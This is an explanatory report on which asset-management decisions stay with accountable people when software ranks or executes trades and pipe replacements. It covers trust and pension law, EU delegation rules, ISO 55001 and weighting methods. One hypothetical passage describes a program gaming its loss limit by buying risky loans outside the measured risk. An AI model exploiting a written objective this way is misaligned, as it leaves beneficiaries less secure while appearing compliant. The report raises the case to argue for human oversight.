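# Human override and retained decision rights in automated asset management

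## What automated asset management is and where people decide

Asset management is the work of deciding what to buy, hold, maintain, replace or sell. Two separate trades use the name. In finance, an asset manager runs a portfolio of shares, bonds and other investments, usually for someone else, such as the members of a pension scheme. In engineering and public services, an asset manager looks after physical assets such as pipes, bridges or buildings for the organisation that owns or operates them.

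Both trades now give part of this work to software. Some programs only gather and sort information. Others rank the options and recommend one, and a smaller number act without waiting for approval. Automated asset management covers all of these. Its central problem is which decisions must stay with an identifiable person, and how that person can override the software, meaning reject, alter or reverse what it recommends or does. A decision right is the authority to make a given decision and have others act on it. A retained decision right is one that a rule, a contract or an internal policy forbids handing to software or to an outside manager.

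Physical and financial asset management both judge assets by how well they serve the owner's objectives. In *Asset Management – an Anatomy*, the Institute of Asset Management (2024), the professional body for physical asset management, describes the discipline as using assets to deliver value and meet the organisation's objectives. The international standard ISO 55001 turns this approach into formal requirements. The guide separates asset management from the narrower job of caring for equipment, because spending more on better assets may not benefit the organisation. Similarly, a portfolio with high expected returns can be wrong for a pension scheme that has to pay pensions next month.

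### The chain from objective to override

Suppose a pension scheme holds £100 million, and its trustees, who are legally responsible for it, have set a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Share prices rise by 20% while bond prices don't change. The scheme now holds £72 million of shares in a total of £112 million, or about 64%. If the trustees allow shares to drift no more than three percentage points from the target, the scheme has to sell some. To get back to 60%, it sells £4.8 million of shares and buys bonds with the money, which is called rebalancing.

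A water company makes a slower decision when it chooses which buried mains to replace, and it will live with the result for decades. This year's budget will replace only a small part of its large network, so the company chooses using what it knows about past bursts, the age and material of each pipe, and the customers each pipe supplies.

Both decisions pass through the same nine steps. In each cell below, the pension scheme comes first and the water company second.

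| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who traditionally decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Pensions owed; service the company must provide | A statement of what the assets are for and how much risk is acceptable | Trustees; the company's board |
| Value weights | The objective and the aims that compete within it | Numbers that fix how much each aim counts | Trustees, with advisers; board and senior managers |
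| Constraints | Law, cash needs and mandate; law, budget and road access | Limits that no option may break | Trustees and compliance staff; finance and legal staff |
| Forecasts | Prices and economic data; burst records and pipe surveys | Expected returns and risks; chances and consequences of failure | Analysts; engineers |
| Ranked options | Everything above | A list of possible trades; a list of mains in order of priority | Portfolio manager; asset planner |
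| Approval | The leading options, with reasons | Authorised trades; a funded programme of work | Investment committee or manager; investment board |
| Execution | The authorised decision | Completed trades; new pipes in the ground | Dealers; contractors and site engineers |
| Monitoring | Holdings and prices; pressure, flow and bursts | Reports and alerts | Risk and compliance staff; operations staff |
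| Override | An alert, or a person's own doubt | A rejected, altered or reversed action | Portfolio manager or chief investment officer; duty engineer or operations manager |

*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article on the CFA Institute's blog, describes how people divide decisions in investment management. Portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge them, investment committees approve allocations, and compliance staff review the activity afterwards. A client or regulator can ask who approved any material trade and why. Physical asset management spreads the work more widely. The Institute of Asset Management describes cross-functional teams at every level, with leaders steering the choice of outcomes.

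Early decisions can leave almost nothing to decide later. Once the trustees have set the target, the permitted drift and the rule for correcting it, the order to sell £4.8 million of shares can be calculated from them. The person who approves that order is only checking the calculation, unless they also have the authority to question the target or delay the sale.

### Estimates and value choices

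Some numbers in the chain are estimates that later evidence can correct, while others are value choices that evidence can inform but cannot settle on its own. An example with invented figures shows the difference.

Main A has a 10% chance of bursting in the next year, and a burst would cut off 200 homes. Main B has a 2% chance, and a burst would cut off a hospital. A simple value function, the formula that turns scores and weights into one figure for ranking, multiplies the chance of a burst by the harm it would do:

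priority = probability of failure × weighted consequence

Main A scores 0.10 × 200 = 20. Main B's score depends on how many homes a hospital counts for. If it counts for 500, main B scores 10 and the company replaces main A first. If it counts for more than 1,000, the company replaces main B first; at 2,000, for example, main B scores 40.

The company can correct the 2% figure if burst records show it was too low, but those records can't settle whether a hospital should count for 500 homes or 2,000. Other facts do bear on that choice, since a hospital with a day's water in its own tanks needs the main less urgently than one without. Even with those facts, someone must still decide how much extra risk the households on main A should carry for the hospital's sake. The Institute of Asset Management holds that, to be useful, value needs to be "a single, organizational consensus" that recognises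 such trade-offs. On that view, the organisation sets the number and the software only applies it.

The pension scheme's 60% target also combines an estimate of how sharply share prices swing with the trustees' value choice about how large a loss to accept for a higher expected return. That choice is part of the target before any rebalancing program runs.

The two kinds of number are not always easy to separate. Many old pipes have poor records, and nima's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) considerations for Information Managers in the built environment* (2026), a guidance paper from a body for information management in construction and property, notes that good data on existing assets is often impossible or too expensive to get. A program must then assume a failure rate for a pipe with no history. Assuming a high rate is safer but costs more than assuming an average one, so this apparently technical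 setting also involves a judgement about which mistake is worse. On a screen, the assumed rate looks the same as a measured one or the hospital's weight, even though correcting a measured rate is technical work and raising the hospital's weight from 500 homes to 2,000 changes the company's policy.

### Doing the task, holding the right and answering for the result

A pension scheme may hire an outside manager whose software works out the trades. The software does the task, but the manager holds the decision right, within limits that the contract sets. The manager answers to the trustees, who still answer to the members for how the scheme performs. Changing who does the task need not change who holds the decision right or who is accountable.

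For built assets, nima holds that the asset owner or service provider remains accountable for decisions and their outcomes however the organisation makes them, including when it uses AI. A water company that buys a ranking tool can therefore complain to the supplier about a bad ranking, but the company is still accountable to its customers for the decisions it makes with the tool.

The decision right is harder to locate once software acts by itself. The CFA Institute article opens with an imagined portfolio that rebalances at 3:07 a.m., when volatility crosses a threshold. The trades go through in the firm's name, although no manager is awake and no committee meets. The article argues that the critical decision has moved from the trade to the design of the system, including its thresholds, limits and rules for alerting people. It is right about where the choice was made, because whoever set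 the threshold decided weeks or years earlier that crossing it would trigger the trades.

The article also claims that accountability becomes "distributed across design, approval, and oversight". This can be a problem when a portfolio slowly builds up too much of one risk without any single trade breaking a limit, because the designers can blame the approvers and the approvers can blame the monitors. The article usefully suggests that a firm ask whether it could clearly tell a client, regulator or board who is accountable for a pattern of trades.

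### Five roles for the person

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) has a scale for how much a person still does. Sheldon Mills wrote the review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of conduct in financial services. He adapted the scale from academic work on AI agents, which are programs that can plan several steps and use other software to carry them out. The scale lists the human's roles from most to least involved. The examples in the last two columns apply it to the pension scheme and the water company.

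| Human role | Division of work | Rebalancing a pension portfolio | Choosing water mains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | A manager asks for the current mix of holdings | A planner asks for a map of past bursts |
| Collaborator | Person and AI work together | They revise a list of trades in turns | They test different budgets in turns |
| Consultant | AI recommends, the person decides | The program proposes a sale and the manager decides | The program ranks the mains and engineers choose |
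| Approver | AI prepares, the person authorises | Orders wait until the manager releases them | Work orders wait until an engineer releases them |
| Observer | AI acts within limits, the person monitors | The program sells whenever shares leave their band | The program issues work orders until the budget runs out |

Mills describes the consultant role in two ways. In one version, AI recommends and the human decides; in the other, AI leads and the human gives guidance. The manager clearly holds the decision right in the first version but may not in the second, where the manager only offers preferences to a program that is leading.

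A practical way to tell systems that recommend from systems that act is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the person is a consultant, nothing happens. If the person is an approver, the steps that need authorisation stop, although Mills requires authorisation only for "key steps" and others may go ahead. If the person is an observer, the trade or work order goes out. An observer can influence an individual action only by stepping in, which in a fast market may mean reversing a trade after it has gone through.

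Real investment systems fall at different points on the scale. The CFA Institute article cites AlphaGPT, which the investment firm Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 it was using. The system autonomously generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past prices. On this description AlphaGPT belongs at consultant, because even a tested idea is still a proposal, although the article presents the system as evidence that autonomous action has arrived. The American retail platforms Robinhood and Public are a clearer case of AI acting. Mills reports that they let customers connect their own AI agents and have them execute trading strategies on set criteria. A customer who does not confirm each trade is an observer. According to the CFA Institute article, BlackRock's Aladdin platform runs risk analytics and rebalancing workflows across more than $21 trillion of assets. Aladdin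 has no single place on the scale, since its position depends on which steps each user leaves to the software.

Software that ranks water mains by failure risk and leaves engineers to choose the year's programme of work is also at the consultant level. One organisation can occupy several roles at once. A pension scheme might let software rebalance within the permitted band, with staff as observers, but use it only for advice when the trustees review the 60% target.

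Mills designed the scale for retail finance. Kirk, Toms and colleagues, in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, warn firms in wholesale markets, where institutions deal with one another, not to assume that the review's findings apply to them. This report uses the scale's terms for a large pension portfolio and for pipes, which are even further from retail finance. It does not assume that the findings apply to either, including Mills's warning that accountability becomes harder to trace as a system moves towards the observer end of the scale.

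### How much is automated now

AI is common in finance and mostly advisory. The newest large UK source is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI and 80% have deployed agents. Most of these agents make recommendations, while people decide and execute. Only 2% of firms have given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expect agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments.

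These percentages come from a small sample. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings, including those on agents, draw on 105 full responses and describe the participants, not the whole sector. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. The previous survey, in 2024, found that one in 50 uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack. Because that survey counted uses and the new one counts firms, the matching figures do not show that nothing has changed.

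Surveys closer to asset management show similar results. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February and March 2026. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI, but few let it call the shots* reports that 55% had built AI into at least one investment process, but only 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions on "investment recommendations or trades". That category includes recommendations as well as trades, so the share whose AI actually trades may be even lower. France's markets regulator, the AMF (2026), found that management companies used AI mainly to analyse data, strengthen compliance and assist managers' decisions.

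How Dutch firms use AI depends heavily on the type of firm. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, covers 323 institutions that responded in the first half of 2025. About half used AI or planned to within a year, chiefly to collect and analyse information, and 78% had no plans to use AI agents in the following 12 months. Among firms that trade with their own money and used or planned to use AI, 65% applied it to tuning the parameters of trading algorithms and 62% to predicting prices. In these firms, AI already influences what trading algorithms do, even where it does not send the orders.

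The answers are also ageing, and agents have spread quickly. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, classed 17% of reported AI uses as agentic and 5% as having the "human out of the loop". It found very few uses of any kind in trading or robo-advice (automated investment advice). The survey took place in the summer of 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA* (2026), and was voluntary and not necessarily representative, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. A year later, a survey by Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission found that 30% of institutions were using agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. Their uses included some trading-related work, with varying degrees of human involvement. The Hong Kong survey covered 20 large financial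 groups and their local affiliates, so the higher figure may reflect the institutions' size as well as the later date.

Large firms' practice fits the cautious reading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026.

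All these figures measure AI, which is narrower than automation. Mills distinguishes the two, noting that adding AI to a process that already ran automatically, such as a loan assessment, does little to change the human role. A conventional program can likewise sell shares without AI or human approval whenever they exceed 63% of a portfolio. A firm can truthfully report that AI does not decide its trades while ordinary algorithms send orders all day. The surveys therefore understate how often investment software acts without a person's approval, and they do not measure by how much.

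They also leave out water companies, highway authorities and other owners of physical assets. For these organisations, the nature of the decision is the better guide. nima advises that AI is probably suitable for automated decisions only where complexity, uncertainty, novelty, criticality, and ethical and security risk are all low. If any of these is higher, AI should inform expert judgement instead. A standard response to a familiar defect could meet this test. Choosing which mains to replace usually would not, because poor records make the choice uncertain, and it is also critical wherever a hospital or a whole district depends on one pipe. Physical work also moves slowly enough for people to check it. A company has months to notice a mistake before it digs up the wrong street, which would be expensive to undo, whereas a fund can sell in a fraction of a second and buy back the next day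 at some cost.

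## Setting the objective

A pension scheme that hires a manager to run its £100 million, or a water company that buys a program to rank its mains, must still decide what the assets are for. Delegation law and asset management standards leave that decision with the owner, though few of them reserve it explicitly. Most do so indirectly, by requiring the owner to write down the objective before anyone else starts work and requiring whoever does the work to follow it.

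### Trusts

A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold assets for the benefit of other people. In England and Wales, section 11 of the *Trustee Act 2000* lets trustees authorise an agent to carry out most of their functions. For a trust that is not a charity, it excludes four:

- deciding whether and how to distribute the trust's assets;
- deciding whether fees and other payments come out of income or capital;
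- appointing a trustee;
- using a power, found in another law or in the trust's own deed, to delegate functions or to appoint someone to hold the assets.

Picking investments is not on this list, and nor is setting the investment objective. On section 11 alone, trustees could hand over both.

Section 15 fills most of that gap. It covers "asset management functions", meaning investing the trust's assets and buying, managing and selling its property. Before an agent can take these on, the trustees must prepare a written policy statement that gives guidance on how to exercise them. They must formulate this guidance with a view to the best interests of the trust. The agreement with the agent must include a promise to comply with the statement and any later revision.

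The government's explanatory notes to the *Trustee Act 2000* treat this as the place for the trust's investment objectives, such as the need for ready cash, the balance between capital growth and income, and any ethical considerations. The balance between growth and income is a value choice. If a trust pays its income to a widow and will pass the capital to her children, high-dividend shares favour her, while shares with good growth prospects favour the children.

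After the agent starts, trustees must keep the arrangement under review under section 22, check that the agent is complying with the statement, and revise the statement if they think it needs revising. If they see a need to step in, they must use whatever powers they have, which include giving the agent directions and ending the appointment.

The requirement has two weak points. According to the notes, the statement can take any form as long as it records the trustees' policy, so a vague one could satisfy section 15, although the trustees owe a duty of care when they prepare it. Trustees who skipped the statement altogether would break the rules, but their agent would still have authority to trade, because under section 24 an appointment remains valid even if the trustees exceeded their powers in making it.

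Charities come closest to an express rule. For them, section 11 instead lists what trustees may delegate: carrying out decisions they have already taken, investing, some kinds of fundraising, and anything a minister adds by order. The *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* base the list on a distinction between raising money for the charity's purposes and carrying those purposes out. A medical charity can therefore use section 11 to hire someone to invest its endowment, but not to decide which disease research to fund.

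### Pension schemes

Section 36 of the *Trustee Act 2000* bars the trustees of an occupational pension scheme from using these powers to appoint an agent to exercise any investment function. They rely instead on section 34 of the *Pensions Act 1995*. In the version in force in July 2014, it lets trustees delegate investment decisions to a fund manager legally authorised to make them. They may not delegate those decisions in any other way, apart from narrow exceptions such as delegation to two or more of the trustees.

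The objective goes into a statement of investment principles, which section 35 defines as a written statement of the principles "governing decisions about investments". Trustees must ensure that someone prepares it, keeps it up to date and reviews it at set intervals. This wording is looser than that of ordinary trust law, which requires trustees to "formulate" the guidance themselves. A consultant can draft a pension scheme's statement and may suggest many of the choices in it.

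Section 36 of the same Act requires trustees and managers to use their investment powers with a view to giving effect to the statement's principles, as far as is reasonably practicable. Trustees are not responsible for the manager's mistakes if they have taken reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager is competent and complies with section 36. Checking trades against the statement therefore helps protect the trustees.

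The sponsoring employer can't use the statement to take control, because section 35 prevents the statement from making any investment conditional on the employer's consent. Members can see what the trustees have decided, because the Pensions Regulator's *Statement of investment principles* requires schemes that must have a statement to publish it online free of charge. These statements change fairly often. The Skanska Pension Fund (2023), for example, adopted one in November 2023 that replaced a version only 14 months old.

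In November 2026, when the government was consulting on draft guidance about trustees' duties, an MP asked what would happen to savers' pots if trustees chose lower-yielding investments because of risks to the economy as a whole. The minister, Torsten Bell, replied that "investment decisions remain for trustees to make" and that the guidance created no new legal duties (UK Parliament, *Workplace Pensions*, 2026).

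### Fund managers

EU law also limits how much a fund manager can give away. For managers of alternative funds, which include hedge funds, private equity and most property funds, the limit is the "letter-box" test in Article 82 of Delegated Regulation 231/2013. A letter-box entity is a manager in name only, and the law stops treating it as the fund's manager. A firm becomes one if any of these is true:

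- it no longer has the expertise and resources to supervise its delegates and manage the risks of delegating;
- it can no longer take the key decisions that belong to senior management, particularly on implementing the fund's general investment policy and strategies;
- it has lost its rights to inspect its delegates and give them instructions, or can't use those rights in practice;
- it delegates investment management to an extent that exceeds, by a substantial margin, what it does itself.

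If a firm hands its portfolio to an outside manager and employs nobody who could question that manager's model, it would fail on the first ground even if its contract let it inspect everything.

Directive 2024/927, which member states had to apply from April 2026, requires at least two natural persons (humans, not companies) to decide how the manager conducts its business. They must work full-time for the firm and live in the EU. They need not approve each trade, but the firm can't fill either position with software.

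These rules protect the objective less directly than trust law does. A fund's rules and offering documents state its objective, and investors accept it when they buy in. Under the letter-box test, the manager must remain able to ensure that the objective is carried out.

### Software under rules written for people

All of this law assumes that the delegate is a person or a firm. The *Pensions Act* allows delegation to a fund manager with legal authorisation, which a program cannot hold. On that wording, trustees can't delegate an investment decision to software, but they can delegate it to a manager who uses software. That manager remains bound by the statement of investment principles.

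The law is less clear when trustees run the program themselves. If the program sells shares at a threshold the trustees have fixed, it only carries out their decision. If it determines when to sell and how much, the trustees may in substance have delegated a discretion that the Act does not let them delegate in this way. The Act has no test for how much choice a program can have before using it amounts to such a delegation.

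Ordinary trusts need a policy statement only when they authorise a "person" to act for them. According to the government's notes, trustees who take investment advice but make the decisions themselves don't need one. That exemption makes sense when software only recommends. But the same wording also seems to exempt trustees who let their own program trade while they watch, and they need a written objective more than trustees who read each recommendation before acting. The letter-box test has a similar gap, since it counts what a firm delegates to outsiders but not what it leaves to its own programs.

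### Physical assets

Owners of pipes and bridges have no equivalent delegation law. The nearest thing is ISO 55001, a voluntary standard, so an organisation that falls short of it risks losing its certificate but breaks no law.

The 2024 edition added clause 4.5, on a decision-making framework. *What does a good Asset Management Decision-Making Framework look like?*, by the engineering consultancy Assetivity, describes the clause's three parts. Under 4.5.1, an organisation uses the framework to "define and determine" the value it wants from its assets and the criteria for decisions that will achieve it. Under 4.5.2, it develops those criteria by considering a decision's possible impacts and how long they last, its complexity and urgency, and whether the organisation's people are capable of making it well. Clause 4.5.3 covers processes, methods and tools.

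For the water company, this means deciding what it wants from its mains before choosing a program (one of the tools in 4.5.3) to rank them. The company might let a duty engineer follow a standard rule when a small pipe bursts at night, but require a full study before it replaces a trunk main that supplies a whole district.

The objective reaches the program through a chain of documents. The board sets objectives for the organisation. The strategic asset management plan turns these into objectives for the assets, and Assetivity notes that the decision-making framework has to be part of this plan. Plans for particular groups of assets follow. According to the *ISO 55001 Asset Management Client Guidebook* (2026), written by the certification body BSI for its customers, the standard's 2024 edition requires top management to approve the strategic plan and ensure that decision criteria match the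 organisation's objectives. It also requires the organisation to keep technologies from outside suppliers in line with the plan. For a bought-in ranking program, this requirement serves roughly the same purpose as a promise by a trust's agent to follow a policy statement.

Top management must approve the strategic plan, whoever or whatever wrote it. ISO defines top management as a person or group of people, so software can draft the plan but can't approve it. According to BSI's list of changes, the new edition has dropped an explicit item on assigning responsibility for establishing and updating the plan, including its objectives. Organisations certified under the 2014 edition have until 28 July 2027 to move to the new one.

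The people who set objectives also need information from those who manage the assets. BSI's guidebook includes a requirement that organisations should not develop their objectives in isolation from their asset management. The Institute of Asset Management similarly argues that an organisation can't sensibly set goals without knowing what assets they would require, so it has to work out the two together over several rounds. A board that promises to halve supply interruptions in two years needs to know whether its contractors could lay enough pipe. Software is well suited to working that out, and the board may change its target after seeing the result.

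### Turning "keep pensions secure" into numbers

Suppose the trustees' statement of investment principles gives the aim as "to keep pensions secure". A program cannot act on that aim until someone supplies a return target, a loss limit and a time horizon.

The figures here are invented. The scheme holds £100 million, and its actuary values the pensions it has promised at £105 million. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore money coming in and going out. Assume that bonds grow as fast as the value of the pensions, and that shares grow 3 percentage points a year faster on average. "Secure" could mean that the assets catch up with the pensions within *T* years, perhaps with a buffer *b* on top:

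extra return needed per year = (105 × (1 + b) ÷ 100)^(1/T) − 1

Dividing the result by 3% gives the proportion of the portfolio that must be in shares. The last column shows the loss if shares then fall by 30% and bonds hold their value.

| Horizon | Buffer | Extra return needed per year | Proportion in shares | Loss if shares fall 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | 0.49% | 16% | £4.9m |
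| 5 years | None | 0.98% | 33% | £9.8m |
| 3 years | None | 1.64% | 55% | £16.4m |
| 10 years | 5% | 0.98% | 33% | £9.8m |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.97% | 66% | £19.7m |

All five rows are reasonable readings of "secure". The trustees' earlier target of 60% in shares would close the gap in just under three years if returns matched the assumptions, but would lose £18 million in the crash. Trustees who chose the word "secure" may not have intended to risk a loss of that size.

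Choosing the horizon means choosing between two risks. A ten-year plan needs few shares, but it leaves the scheme short of money for longer, and members would suffer if the employer failed in the meantime. A three-year plan shortens that period but needs more shares, so it would lose much more in a crash. A pensioner of 80 and an employee of 35 could reasonably disagree about which plan is safer.

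The return target depends on the horizon and on what counts as paying a pension. Trustees might aim to pay only what the scheme has promised, or also try to protect members against rising prices beyond what its rules guarantee. If the extra protection added 5% to the £105 million, the scheme would need the same return as with a 5% buffer. Conway reports in *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* that the government's draft guidance would let trustees consider members' future living costs where there is a credible financial connection.

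The loss limit sets how large a loss the employer, or the members if the employer can't pay, will have to absorb. The 30% fall is also partly the trustees' choice. Past prices show how often shares have fallen that far, but the trustees decide whether to prepare for that or for something worse. In a 50% fall, the five-year plan without a buffer would lose £16.3 million instead of £9.8 million.

Suppose the trustees want to close the gap in three years and lose no more than £10 million in the 30% fall. On these assumptions, no mix of shares and bonds would achieve both. A program can find this conflict instantly, but its calculations don't show whether the trustees should allow more time or risk a larger loss.

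English law leaves the same choices open. The leading case, *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), requires trustees to seek the best return "judged in relation to the risks of the investments in question". A&O Shearman's *The Evolution Of Fiduciary Duty For UK Pension Schemes As Institutional Investors* (2026) points out that trustees must still ask over what period to measure the risk.

Sometimes the government sets a number itself. From April 2027, a scheme that wants to pay spare money back to its employer must be fully funded on a "low dependency" basis, meaning that it is not expected to need more money from the employer. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026), a weekly update of 30 November, the actuary will assess whether the scheme is "expected to" stay fully funded for three years. The earlier proposal was "at least as likely as not", a probability of at least 50%. The new phrase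 gives no probability, so the actuary must judge what probability is high enough. Trustees can add a buffer.

### Should people keep this decision?

The strongest reason to leave the choice of objective to people is that it imposes risks on others. Whichever row of the table the trustees choose, some members or the employer will carry a risk they didn't pick. Unlike a program or the company that sells it, trustees have the standing to impose that risk because the law gives them the job of acting for the members, who can hold them to it.

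Parliament argued over this standing in 2026, when the government wanted a reserve power to make certain workplace pension providers invest in particular kinds of asset and the House of Lords resisted. Under the compromise, as Mondaq's *"Landmark" Pension Schemes Act Passed* describes it, ministers can use the power once, between 2028 and 2032, to require up to 10% in private markets, half of it in the UK. Any requirement lapses at the end of 2035, and trustees or providers can obtain an exemption if they reasonably conclude that the investment is unlikely to be in members' interests. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to Flanagan's *Pension Schemes Bill becomes law* (2026). The dispute was between ministers and trustees, both of whom answer to someone for the result. Legitimacy is therefore a reason for accountable people to set the objective, but they need not be board members.

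Another reason is that a written objective never covers everything its writers care about. Say the trustees give a program the five-year horizon and the £10 million limit on losses if shares fall 30%. To raise returns, it could sell some bonds and buy loans to heavily indebted companies. The loans would probably lose value in the same crash, but the measured loss would stay within the limit because it counts only shares. The program would have followed its instructions and left the pensions less secure. Someone who knows why the limit exists can see the problem and rewrite the limit. Longer instructions would help, but nobody can foresee every investment a program might find.

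Boards, however, are often bad at setting objectives. Assetivity observes that organisations often set targets for cost, benefit, risk and time separately, with little effort to see how they affect each other. Its example is "Zero Harm", which sounds admirable but is expensive to pursue and may cut output if work stops for every minor hazard. The government evidently thinks pension boards could improve too. The 16 November update of A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) reports plans for competency frameworks for trustees, training that covers AI, and a duty on chairs to assess their board's mix of skills.

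Software might set a better objective by inferring what a board wants from its past decisions. A program could read 20 years of minutes and trades and find the loss limit that best explains them. The result would at least be a definite number, and probably a more consistent one than a committee would draft in a hurry.

The same behaviour can fit several objectives. Suppose the trustees' written limit on losses is £18 million, but in two past crashes they sold shares once losses reached £9 million. £9 million may have been their real limit, the employer may have been close to collapse in both years, or the trustees may have panicked. The trades would look the same in all three cases, and the minutes may not show which explanation is right, since few boards record that they panicked. A program that adopts £9 million as the objective could turn a mistake into policy. More records from the same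 board would not necessarily help, because it may have made the same mistake every time. The record also reflects the scheme's members at the time, who may have been younger than its current members.

The inference is better used as advice. The program can show the trustees that they have twice acted as if their limit were £9 million, and the trustees can decide whether to change the limit or their behaviour. Human advisers already have much the same role under the *Pensions Act*. Before investing, trustees must obtain and consider proper advice, given or confirmed in writing, and then make the decision themselves.

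This reply fails if the board adopts whatever draft it receives. If the trustees write "keep pensions secure" and the software supplier fills in five years and £10 million, the supplier has set the objective, even though the statement belongs to the trustees. The law does little to prevent this, because it requires a statement but doesn't require numbers in it. Boards can prevent it by putting the horizon, the loss limit and the return target in the statement, along with the options they rejected. Conway reports that the draft guidance already encourages trustees to challenge their advisers where necessary and to document their reasons. If trustees did the same with software, they could explain, without asking the supplier, why they chose five years over three.

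## Choosing how much each value counts

After a water company's board has decided what its mains and dams are for, it must still choose between projects that serve different aims. One project may save lives while another prevents supply interruptions, and the budget may cover only one. The company's software can rank the projects once each aim has a value weight, so whoever sets the weights strongly influences what the company builds.

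### Adding unlike things together

The usual value function for several aims is a weighted sum:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

- *a* is an option, such as replacing a particular main.
- *i* stands for each aim in turn, such as safety.
- vᵢ(a) is the option's score on that aim, here from 0 to 100.
- wᵢ is the aim's weight. The weights add up to 1.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the results for all the aims.
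- V(a) is the option's total value, which the program uses for ranking.

Suppose the company can afford either to replace a water main or to rebuild a spillway, the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam. A score of 0 means the project brings no improvement on that aim, and 100 means the largest improvement on the scale. The figures are invented.

| Aim | Water main | Spillway | First weights | Second weights |
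|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30 | 90 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reliability | 90 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Carbon | 20 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total for the main** | | | 58 | 46 |
| **Total for the spillway** | | | 50 | 62 |

With the first weights, the main's total is (0.3 × 30) + (0.5 × 90) + (0.2 × 20) = 58, which is 8 points higher than the spillway's. With the second weights and the same scores from the engineers, the spillway's total is 16 points higher than the main's.

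The board can calculate the safety weight at which the ranking flips. If carbon stays at 0.2, a safety weight of *w* leaves 0.8 − *w* for reliability. The main then scores 76 − 60*w* and the spillway 32 + 60*w*, and the two are equal when *w* is about 0.37. If every board member wants a safety weight between 0.4 and 0.6, they don't need to agree on an exact figure, because the spillway ranks first throughout that range. If some want 0.3 and others 0.5, the weight they settle on determines which project ranks first.

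The choice of project depends on the scales as well as the weights. Suppose a reliability score of 100 means that 10,000 homes avoid a day without water. The main would protect 9,000 homes and the spillway 3,000, so they score 90 and 30. An analyst then adds a much larger project to the list and widens the scale, so that 100 now means 20,000 homes. The two reliability scores fall to 45 and 15. With the first weights, the main now scores 35.5 overall and the spillway 42.5, so the company builds the spillway instead.

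The weights have not changed, but the weight of 0.5 now covers 20,000 homes instead of 10,000, so each home counts for half as much. Changing the scale therefore needs the same approval as changing a weight, even if the analyst considers it housekeeping.

A weighted sum also assumes that a gain on one aim is worth the same whatever happens on the others, which is not always true. Suppose the main supplies a village just below the dam. If the dam fails and washes the village away, keeping the village's taps running is worth little, so adding the scores would overstate the value of the main.

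### Asking about the swing

Decision analysts address the scale problem with swing weighting, which ties each weight to the range of its scale. The analyst asks the board to imagine a project that scores 0 on everything and to pick the one aim it would most like to move from 0 to 100. Say the board picks reliability, where the full swing represents 10,000 homes. That swing gets 100 points. The board then gives the full swing on safety 60 points and the full swing on carbon 40. Dividing each by the total of 200 gives 0.3 for safety, 0.5 for reliability and 0.2 for carbon, which are the first weights in the table.

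If the analyst widens the reliability scale, the board has to judge again how much the full swing matters. A swing of 20,000 homes is worth twice as much to the board as one of 10,000, so reliability gets 200 points, while the other two values keep their 60 and 40. The new weights are 0.67 for reliability and 0.20 and 0.13 for the others. The main scores about 38.7 and the spillway 33.3, so the main still ranks first, by the same ratio as before.

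The method depends on asking about the actual range of outcomes among the projects on the board's list. Most boards would put safety first if asked simply how important it is. But the same board might give safety a small weight if asked how much the difference between the worst and best projects matters, because the projects hardly differ in the lives they would save. That weight would be correct, but hard to explain publicly.

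People may also adjust their points too little when a range changes. The analyst can check for this by asking the board directly how many homes' supply it would give up to prevent one death. If the answer doesn't match the weights, the board has to revise one or the other.

### Weights that don't look like weights

One of the numbers that affect the balance between aims but never appear in a list of weights is the discount rate, which converts future costs and benefits into today's money. Avoiding £1 million of flood damage in 50 years' time counts as about £228,000 now at a rate of 3% a year, but only about £87,000 at 5%. Interest rates and economic growth are relevant to the choice of rate, but that choice also sets how much people living in 50 years count relative to those who pay water bills today.

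Choices about how much each value counts often appear alongside ordinary estimates. A proposed decision from the California Public Utilities Commission lists the inputs for a cost-benefit test of programmes for small, local energy resources. They include a 3% discount rate, a 2.3% leakage rate for natural gas and $14 per megawatt-hour for air quality. Only the leakage rate is purely an estimate, since the air-quality figure also includes a price for ill health.

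Another choice is what monetary value to put on a life. Economists estimate the "value of a statistical life" from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A program that measures benefits in money needs such a figure before it can compare work on a spillway with work on a water main.

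Default settings can also affect how much each value counts. The Energy Networks Association's *DNO CNAIM V3.0 Methodology Changes Explained* (2026) sets out proposed changes to the method Britain's electricity distributors share for scoring the condition of their equipment, in which a higher health score means worse condition. For batteries and some overhead lines, the distributors want to raise the cap on the starting score from 5.5 to 8, because they have few inspection results and must rely more on age. The change may well be sensible, but it would also strengthen the case for spending money on an old battery that nobody has inspected, relative to a transformer with recorded faults.

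### The same choice in an investment portfolio

Investment software often has one weight that matters more than any other. In mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, the program looks for the portfolio with the highest value of

U = μ − (λ ÷ 2) × σ²

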